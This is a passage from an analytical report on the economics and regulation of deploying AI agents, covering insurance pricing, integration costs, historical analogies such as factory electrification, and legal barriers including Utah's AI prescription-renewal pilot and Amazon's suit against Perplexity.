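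A $25 million limit would still cover the furniture maker's loss six times over. Low limits are therefore mainly a problem for developers and very large deployers, many of which can absorb losses themselves. Smaller firms are more likely to find that a policy costs too much or doesn't cover what they do. AXA XL, for example, has added generative AI to its cyber insurance, but only for companies that develop or run their own models, and most deployers use somebody else's.

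More kinds of AI insurance were becoming available by late 2026. Munich Re, which has sold AI insurance since 2018, agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla covers inaccurate output and underperforming models, with limits of up to $25 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. In November, Cowbell began to offer small and medium-sized firms insurance specifically for agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). In China, four government bodies told insurers in March 2026 to support AI and other priority technologies. The state-controlled insurer PICC is testing a policy there for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content.

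### Standards and inspections

Insurers have dealt with unfamiliar technology before by paying for inspections. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, is trying a similar approach with agents. It offers up to $50 million of cover to customers whose agents meet its standard, AIUC-1, and outside assessors retest the agents every quarter.

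Connecticut plans to license up to five private organisations to verify AI systems, in a pilot that begins in July 2027. Verification will be voluntary, but courts will give it some weight as evidence if someone later sues. Allen recommends that other governments adopt the idea. Fathom, the non-profit that developed it, sponsored Allen's paper.

Inspections can reduce information asymmetry, but agents change faster than electrical appliances, so a one-year certificate could still be valid after the model it described had been replaced. Data on past claims goes out of date just as quickly, so Trout and colleagues propose that insurers base prices partly on tests of an agent's current performance. Their argument can be judged on its merits, though Trout's company has a commercial interest in the approach.

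### Pricing from an agent's own records

An agent is easier to insure than an employee in one respect, because it can leave a record of every command it gave. Xu and colleagues propose calculating premiums from these records, called traces.

Their method scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could damage, how uncertain its effect is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an agent that only reads files gets a score of zero. The method combines the scores with the customer's type of business and the value of its assets to estimate the expected claim:

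L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the amount the customer pays first) and C is the policy limit. The customer also bears a share ρ of the loss above the deductible, and v is a factor that reduces the claim if the record doesn't clearly show that the agent was responsible. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000, ρ is 10% and v is 0.8. If the loss is well under the limit, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $720.

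The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real traces from coding agents. On the simulated tasks, charging every customer of the same agent one price missed the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces cut the error to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake subsidised those that used agents for financial work. When the researchers let customers leave, the low-risk ones did, and the price rose for the rest.

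These results are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers' own rules supplied both the losses and the prices. No insurer has published enough claims about agents to test the method. Reviewers accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels they checked without changes, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score had an area under the curve of only 0.637, about the same as Epic's sepsis model had at the University of Michigan.

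The study is more persuasive in showing that an accurate premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it. Losses fell only when the researchers also used the traces to decide which tasks needed review before the agent took a risky action. On the real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of tasks this way cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers had to check 51.3% of tasks to do as well.

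Even with a heavy surcharge for extreme losses, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and costs only 79.8% of the time, and the surcharge drove some buyers away. The solvency calculation did not include outside capital.

Xu and colleagues also argue that an insurer can't price coverage for a general-purpose agent. The more kinds of tasks an agent can do, the more past tasks the insurer needs data on to set a reliable price, and an agent with no fixed role has no limit on the kinds of tasks it can do. The insurer would need data on fewer tasks for an agent that only approves refunds up to $200. Many firms already restrict their agents to narrow jobs to limit losses from errors, and the same restrictions should make the agents easier to insure.

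### Is an uninsurable activity in effect prohibited?

Allen argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Allen's main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports refused entry to ships without that insurance.

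Most AI agents can be deployed without proof of insurance. A retailer that automates its own refunds, for example, usually doesn't have to show any. But some deployers do have to prove that they are insured, such as builders bidding for contracts or doctors seeking privileges at a hospital. If clients and hospitals begin to require that this insurance cover AI, policies that exclude it could keep agents out of that work.

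Large firms can also bear the risk themselves. Some set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive lets its parent keep operating but doesn't increase the insurance available to other firms.

Insurers may not use their right to exclude AI. AIG obtained approval for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. The broker Marsh has asked insurers not to exclude AI broadly, and its chief executive reported "very limited claim activity to date", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, but a broker hoping to sell AI policies would have more reason to exaggerate claims than to play them down. Allen also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who consider the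 worries about insurability exaggerated or unwarranted because existing policies pay some AI claims.

Many firms may not know that they have lost cover, in which case the loss can't deter them from using agents. In the Geneva Association's early 2025 survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance covered generative AI. Many were probably right at the time, since few policies excluded it. But insurers usually add exclusions when a policy is renewed, and *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that brokers were still urging clients to check their wording in October 2026. Kenneally says that most companies have lost protection without realising it, though she offers no survey to support this.

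Use of agents grew in the first months of the exclusions. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose in the year to mid-2026, but the share of smaller ones did not. This would fit if insurance mattered mainly to firms that can't absorb a loss, but smaller firms also have less money and expertise, and many policies had not yet come up for renewal. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were concerned about errors and malfunctions. A firm might have that concern with or without insurance.

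Insurance may affect how firms use agents more than whether they use them. The broker Lockton warned that transactions without human involvement could lead insurers to change their terms and prices (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). If insurers charge much less when a person approves each payment, many firms will keep that approval step even after the agent is reliable enough to work alone.

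### What happened with cyber insurance

The history of cyber insurance is a better guide to insuring agents than the tanker example. Insurers began to sell it in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. It took roughly 20 years to grow into a mature, separate market, as insurers removed digital losses from standard policies. Large data breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers much of the data they needed to set prices.

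A lack of insurance does not necessarily stop businesses from adopting a technology. They connected to the internet, took card payments online and moved their records onto networks while most of the resulting risk had little or no insurance.

Some cyber incidents hit many firms at once, so cyber risk differs less from AI risk than Allen suggests. Allen expects AI to be harder to insure because one faulty model can affect thousands of firms, whereas a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. But in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers in a day. Cyber insurers have survived some losses of this kind, though none as large as a serious fault in a leading model might cause.

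Cyber insurance also improved security less than its supporters had hoped. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance criminals. AI insurance could likewise become easy to buy without making agents safer.

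### Government backstops

For a few risks, governments have covered losses that private insurers wouldn't. American insurers in the 1950s would cover only $60 million per nuclear reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Under the present version, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The federal government backs both the insurance and the operators' contributions.

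Terrorism insurance followed a similar course. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew cover, and construction projects stalled because lenders wouldn't finance large buildings without it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the US government to share the largest losses. Britain had set up a comparable scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombs in London.

In both American cases, a lack of insurance held back investment because a single accident could have ruined a power company, and property developers depended on lenders who required cover. Most firms that use agents in 2026 are in neither position. The nuclear comparison better fits the developers of the most powerful models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed that governments require these developers to buy liability insurance.

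Allen wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for AI losses in case it is needed, and describes a version sketched by Trout and colleagues. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe, an industry-funded pool would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. Making the industry pay first is meant to limit moral hazard, since developers who expect a bailout have less reason to prevent the disaster.

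It would be hard to decide when such a scheme should pay. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, so there would be little dispute about whether an accident had happened. A faulty model could cause thousands of separate losses in different industries, and someone would have to establish that they shared a cause. The drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack because the insurers argued that it was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

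### Whether better models make agents insurable

Better models should make independent mistakes much cheaper to insure. If a new model cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.1% for each of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, their combined losses fall to an average of $1 million a year and reach about $5 million in a very bad year. Each firm's premium then drops from about $10,900 to about $1,400.

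If the probability of a fault shared by all customers also falls from 1% to 0.1%, the insurer still needs $1 billion to pay everyone when it happens, so the premium only drops from $100,000 to about $92,000. The insurer could charge far less by holding less money, but it would then fail in the year all its customers claimed. Better models may also make losses more correlated if more firms choose the same leading model and trust it with larger decisions.

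Insurers also have trouble assessing the most capable models when developers restrict access to them. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases, along with public benchmarks on which the best models already got nearly the maximum score, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Improvements in AI are therefore likely to help insurers most with narrow agents whose mistakes are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay for, and least with rare faults that many firms share.

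## The cost of fitting agents into organisations

Even with a reliable agent and a willing insurer, a firm has to fit the agent into the way it works. Suppose the furniture maker wants an agent to handle the 40,000 invoices its suppliers send each year. The agent would save $430,000 of staff time a year, after subtracting the time staff spend checking its work, and would cost about $30,000 a year to run. Setting it up would cost $1 million.

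Most of the job is three-way matching. Before paying an invoice, a clerk compares it with the purchase order, which lists what the firm agreed to buy, and the goods receipt, which lists what arrived. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes a version with six invoices. The agent must list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match in full. In one variant, a correction for rejected goods stops an invoice from matching. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" when the agent posts an invoice, and the agent must check the ledger to see whether the posting went through.

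This test gives the agent orders, receipts and invoices it can already open. A real firm has to pay for that access, and for much other work, before the agent can start.

### What the $1 million buys

Suppose $400,000 of it goes on connecting software and data. The furniture maker keeps purchase orders in a 20-year-old program and goods receipts in a separate warehouse system, and its invoices arrive by email. Newer programs usually have an API, a documented way for other software to send them commands, but the old one may not. The same sawmill may also appear under three different names. *Agentic Nesting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual ways of linking such programs tie them too tightly together and cost more and more to maintain. It proposes giving each old application its own agent, with a central agent to divide up the work. The firm could then keep its old programs,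 but each added agent could misread a request.

Setting permissions costs another $100,000. Firms normally stop any one employee from both adding a supplier and approving payments to it, because that person could pay a supplier that doesn't exist. An agent that inherits the access of several clerks would break this rule. The furniture maker might let its agent post matching invoices below $10,000 but never change a supplier's bank details. Somebody has to choose those limits, build them into the software and test them.

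The firm spends $200,000 on writing down what its clerks know, such as that one supplier always charges a pallet deposit and refunds it a month later, or that the production manager accepts short deliveries of veneer, if they are 3% short, but not short deliveries of hinges. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about agents in small and medium-sized companies, argues that a firm can buy a model but can't outsource this kind of knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay to explain why AI may spread slowly. If the knowledge is unwritten and firms are reluctant to share data, an agent may have to learn complex tasks separately in each organisation.

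The last $300,000 pays for redesigning the work. Clerks who used to process every invoice will handle only the disputed ones, which takes different training and more authority. The warehouse will have to record deliveries the same day instead of once a week, because the agent needs those records to match invoices to receipts. The warehouse will therefore have more work, while the finance department gets the savings. Similarly, with Sedasys, clinics bore the costs while insurers got the savings.

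### Running the model

The yearly running cost depends heavily on the difficult cases. If an agent handles 40,000 invoices a year, the model might cost 30 cents for each invoice that matches and $5 for each one that doesn't, because the agent has to search contracts and old emails. If a tenth of the invoices don't match, the model costs $30,800 a year, and about two-thirds of that goes on those invoices.

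For the furniture maker this is a small sum compared with the savings. But in McKinsey's August 2026 report, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 20% of respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. The share was 25% in technology and 12% in consumer goods and retail. Firms that attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI, and described its value as significant, were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Running costs therefore seem to limit organisations that already use agents heavily more than they stop others from starting.

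These costs are also hard to predict. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports that 93% of survey respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. A firm can overspend on something that is still worth the money, so this is better evidence of bad forecasting than of poor returns. McKinsey sells advice on cutting such costs.

### Twelve companies and their experiments

Some firms have agents that work in trials but don't put them into everyday use. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where staff use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited tasks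 such as reviewing code. One had reached level 3, where several agents split a job under human direction.

The same four barriers came up repeatedly.

- Context management: the relevant code, documents and requirements sit in separate places, and together they are often more than a model can take in at once.
- Proprietary content: models do worse with a company's own programming languages, definitions and hardware tools, which hardly appear in their training data.
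- Non-determinism and qualification: an agent may behave differently on the same input, and tests can't establish that its output does what the developers intended.
- Data confidentiality: some information may not leave the premises, so companies use smaller models on their own machines, which are less capable.

Four of the companies had gone further in experimenting with agents than in using them in production. One used an agent to search for scattered product knowledge, but avoided AI-written code for its embedded systems (software built into devices) because the code was too hard to review and debug. A participant there thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, since "the agents do not have all the information". Another had evaluated code-review agents but had not added them to its workflow.

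A third company, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a group of agents that assessed how serious different malfunctions would be. It could not document the limits of the system's behaviour, as safety rules required. The fourth already used code-review agents regularly, and they reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. But it had not extended them to the whole development process. Just keeping the agents' store of internal documents up to date with the changing code took substantial work.

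The company at level 3 had a single cloud platform and little old software, which suggests that old software was part of the problem elsewhere, though one company is weak evidence. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and relied on their accounts. Software development is also a favourable case, because developers can run a program to see whether it works. The furniture maker can similarly check quantities and prices by three-way matching, but no test can establish whether it should accept a short delivery.

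### Electric motors and factory layout

Narayanan and Kapoor base part of their forecast of slow diffusion on the economic historian Paul David's research into how American factories adopted electricity.

In a typical factory in the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), owners had to put machines in rows parallel to the shafts, even if materials would have moved faster in another order. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

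The first factory owners to buy large electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. From the 1890s, some switched to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and move one machine without stopping the others. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports of 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from owners who were pleased with their purchase, but the gains they described are many times larger than the fuel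 savings.

Most factories took decades to adopt electric motors. The motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, but they supplied less than 5% of factory power capacity in 1899 and passed half only around 1919. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that the productivity of American manufacturing, meaning output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

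David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to steam-powered factories that still worked, which owners had no financial reason to scrap. Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914. The surge had other causes besides new layouts. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to prices, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers for longer.

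If the furniture maker replaces a clerk with an agent but keeps the weekly receipts and the old approvals, it is doing roughly what the first owners did when they attached a motor to the old shaft. McKinsey's survey fits this pattern. Nearly three-quarters of the firms that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of it, compared with one-quarter of the rest. But the first group had only 92 respondents, and well-managed firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

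The history of factory electrification is a poor guide to how long agents will take to adopt. Adoption could be faster because changes can be easier to test and undo. A factory owner often needed a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, while the furniture maker can try a new invoice process in one office and reverse it a month later. But adoption could also be slower, because buildings wear out and owners can redesign the work when they replace them, while old software can run for decades without needing to be replaced.

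### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can look unproductive while firms reorganise around it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) observe in *The Productivity J-Curve* that technologies such as AI require large intangible investments, including new ways of working, which national accounts measure poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are making these investments and overstate it once the benefits arrive.

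Suppose a company of 100 people produces $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them leave their usual work to write down rules and redesign the invoice process. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the new rules and process are worth about $1 million that statisticians don't count. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce $10.4 million. Measured productivity is now 4% above its starting level. The company appears to have become more efficient, but it is earning a return on the uncounted investment from the first year. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

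Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data on computer hardware and software. When they counted the related intangible investments, the productivity level at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official measures.

This is a good reason not to dismiss agents just because most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on productivity, but it isn't evidence that the gains will come. A company that wasted $1 million on a failed integration would show the same dip in the first year as one whose integration later succeeded, and nobody could tell from the early figures which was which. The 15.9% estimate also concerns computers in general, in years before firms had agents based on language models.

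### Agents that do their own integration

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't rebuild a factory around itself, an agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that agents can write connectors between programs, match the fields of one database to those of another, and update this code when an API changes. If so, integration costs should fall as models improve, much as the cost of errors does.

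Coding agents provide the best evidence for this. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) describes a specialised system that built agents for business workflows, and these agents passed every end-to-end test on the first attempt without human help. But the system started from a formal diagram of each workflow and a specification of each API, so someone had already written down how the work should be done. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues for simple agents that write their own code to operate business software, again where APIs are available.

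In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) studied a case closer to the furniture maker's. A program for managing shopping malls had been in use for more than two decades and was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code to rewrite 12 of its features in a modern language, with one standard prompt for each feature and no human feedback. They then checked how far the new code applied the same business rules and stored the same data.

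The six simplest features, such as lists of colours and brands, were 92% equivalent to the originals. Four of medium difficulty reached 81%. The two hardest, including the workflow for purchase requests with its several levels of approval, reached only 47%. A session took about five minutes on average, and the model cost $1.66 for a simple feature and $10.28 for a hard one.

At those prices the firm could afford hundreds of attempts, so the cost of writing code is no longer much of an obstacle. Checking the result took far more human effort. The engineer who maintained the old program first had to go through it by hand and list 331 rules and database operations, because otherwise nobody would have known what the new version lacked. The 47% is probably too pessimistic for late 2026, because Alves and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and a real project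 would allow corrections.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) lists what coding agents still found difficult that spring, including undocumented rules in old software, knowledge that exists only in an organisation's habits, links among many systems, and processes that require groups with competing demands to agree. Better models should make steady progress on the first three. An agent could read ten years of invoices, interview the clerks, and discover that a firm always pays one sawmill 3% more than the agreed price. But it can't tell from the records whether the firm should keep paying extra. The payments may have begun as a favour or as a mistake, and someone with authority over the firm's money has to decide whether to continue them.

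A very capable agent might avoid most of the work of connecting it to an organisation's systems by using the same screens and passwords as a clerk. This would make a basic deployment much cheaper, but it would leave the old process in place, with the delays that a redesign would remove.

| Cost | What better models can take over | What people still have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software and data | Writing and repairing the code | Which record is correct when two conflict |
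| Setting permissions | Drafting the limits and testing them | How much authority to give, and who answers for it |
| Writing down knowledge | Finding patterns in old records and interviewing staff | Which habits should become rules |
| Redesigning the work | Proposing and simulating new processes | Who gives up work, staff or control |
| Running the model | Doing the same task for less money | How much to spend |

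Some of this agreement must come from outside the firm, since a supplier may refuse to let the agent into its ordering website. Agents can also make agreement inside the firm easier to reach. A warehouse manager may accept a new process sooner after trying a working version that an agent built overnight. The owner of a small workshop can settle everything in the right-hand column in an afternoon, while a hospital may need the consent of several departments and a union. A new company has no old habits to change and can organise itself around agents from the start.

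Small firms have less work over which to spread the cost. A workshop with 4,000 invoices a year would save about $40,000, so a $1 million integration would take 25 years to pay for itself. This may be one reason why large organisations lead in McKinsey's survey despite having more old software and more people to persuade. If agents make integration much cheaper, small firms with simple processes could gain the most.

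### When it pays to wait

The prospect of cheaper integration can delay deployment. Suppose the furniture maker will replace its accounting system in five years, so any integration it builds before then will be useful only until the replacement. If it starts today, it spends $1 million and earns $400,000 a year for five years, a net gain of $1 million. If the cost halves next year, the firm can wait, spend $500,000 and earn $400,000 a year for the remaining four years, a net gain of $1.1 million. Waiting a second year would reduce the net gain to $950,000, even if the cost halved again to $250,000, because only three years of earnings would remain.

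Waiting a year is worthwhile if the cost falls by more than the $400,000 in earnings the firm gives up. If the cost stays at $1 million, a firm that waited gains only $600,000. The chance of the cost halving must therefore be above 80% for waiting to have the higher expected gain.

A firm might also wait to see whether an agent works for a competitor. Suppose the cost will stay at $1 million, but the agent is equally likely to earn $800,000 a year or nothing. Investing now gains the firm $1.0 million on average. If it can find out whether the agent works by watching a competitor for a year, it will invest only if the agent does, and its average gain rises to $1.1 million. But the firm learns nothing if every furniture maker waits for another to go first, and it learns little if success depends on knowledge particular to each firm.

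Most firms don't seem to be holding back entirely. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year. Firms could still be postponing expensive integration work while they buy chatbots and coding tools, which need less of it.

Whether the furniture maker should wait depends on which part of the $1 million cost is falling. Coding agents mainly reduce the $400,000 for connecting software and data. If that halves and nothing else changes, the project will cost $800,000 next year, and waiting will bring a net gain of $800,000, compared with $1 million from starting today. Even if connecting became free, waiting would only match that $1 million. The delay makes sense only if documentation and redesign get cheaper too. If the warehouse and the finance department will need a year to agree on a new process, the firm can start those talks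 now and leave the connecting until last, when it will cost least.

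## Rules and refusals that keep agents out

A firm that has integrated an agent into its own work may still need someone else's permission to use it. A regulator may have to approve a product before anyone can sell it. The law may reserve a job for licensed people, or let an agent do it but place duties on the organisation using it. A website owner or a bank may also refuse the agent access. These permissions come from different people, so a company that gets one may still lack another.

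### Approval before sale

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease usually counts as a medical device, and its maker needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The maker has to define what the software is for and provide evidence that it works for that purpose. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR could do this because the software makes one kind of decision from one kind of photograph. A general-purpose agent might read scans, adjust insulin doses and answer patients' questions equally well, but its developer would have to prove that it works for each use separately.

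In 2016, Congress exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. A program that recommends a treatment to a doctor is exempt if, among other conditions, the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation. The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026, so more programs can offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Software that acts without a clinician or advises patients directly doesn't qualify. A hospital may therefore be able to use a model to advise doctors but not buy the same model to make decisions itself.

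Developers can also avoid the approval rule by describing a product differently. When OpenAI launched a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Some patients will surely use it for both. Approval rules restrict what companies can sell to clinics much more than what people do at home.

### Licences that only people can hold

FDA approval alone would not let an agent prescribe drugs. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed under state law, and states license people, so even an agent that always chose the right drug would have no licence. State legislatures could change their licensing laws, and a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

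State supreme courts can usually change the rules for legal work in the United States. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI system feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive called off the plan after, by his account, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution. The rules clearly stopped this deployment, but the system may not have been capable. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and the company paid $193,000 to settle.

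In May 2025, England's solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to recover small unpaid debts. Clients approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law. The regulator didn't have to decide whether software can be a lawyer, because it licensed a firm whose named solicitors answer for the work and can lose their careers over it.

Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy in August 2025. Slingshot AI then stopped offering its therapy chatbot, Ash, in the state. General chatbots remained available there, although many people use them for the same purpose.

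### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing what happens when a state lifts the licensing barrier. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules for a company, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the state's first such arrangement for renewing prescriptions. Doctronic, a health technology company, began the pilot in January 2026. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot could end if the FDA decided to intervene.

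The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the intended process. A patient confirms their identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history. It then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

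The agent's authority is narrow. It can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and doctors must review its output for the first 250 patients. It can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

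In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. So in every 100 requests, the agent recommended renewing six or seven prescriptions that a doctor would not have renewed in the same way.

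That rate is too high for unsupervised use if the disagreements were serious. If a doctor's review costs $20 and every disagreement was the agent's mistake, then by the reliability formula, review is worth paying for whenever a wrong renewal causes more than about $220 of harm on average. Many disagreements may have been harmless, for example if the doctor only wanted a recent blood test first. But the reviewers may also have missed errors, because they worked for Doctronic and people who see a recommendation before making up their own minds tend to agree with it. The state has begun an independent review.

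Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals. The state's AI office replied that doctors still reviewed every recommendation in the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The board had some reason to worry about the next phase. Even 250 flawless cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Before the pilot, the state had also been impressed by a Doctronic study in which the company's AI matched the clinician's treatment plan in 99% of cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). That study covered urgent-care appointments, a different task from renewals.

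Doctronic could not lawfully have run the programme in Utah without the waiver. But when the May results came out, the agent still wasn't renewing any prescriptions without a doctor. Utah had replaced a prohibition with a requirement for evidence, which also takes time to gather.

### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act allows agents to do sensitive work but imposes duties on those who deploy them. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay loans, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also tell workers, and the people affected by decisions, that it is using the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever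 is higher.

Under these terms, even an agent that performs well can be unattractive, because the oversight costs money however few mistakes the agent makes. A general-purpose agent also carries the risk that a new use will bring new legal duties. If the furniture maker buys one to match invoices, the high-risk rules don't apply. But if its personnel department then uses the agent to rank job applicants, the company may take on the legal duties of the system's provider, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

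The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys. Companies therefore can't yet measure how the duties affect deployment and can only say what they expect. The timetable might even speed up some projects, since most systems in use before the deadline are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design.

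An older European rule already constrains agents. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions exist, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand a human review. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud, finding that human involvement was little more than symbolic. A firm whose clerk approves 400 drafts a day could have the same problem, because the law requires a reviewer with enough time and authority to disagree.

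### Amazon's refusal

A website's owner can refuse an agent even if no regulator objects. The best-documented case is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's visits. Amazon sued in November 2025.

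Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order.

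The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers using a tool, and that Perplexity had probably not broken either law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The ruling also did not resolve contract claims.

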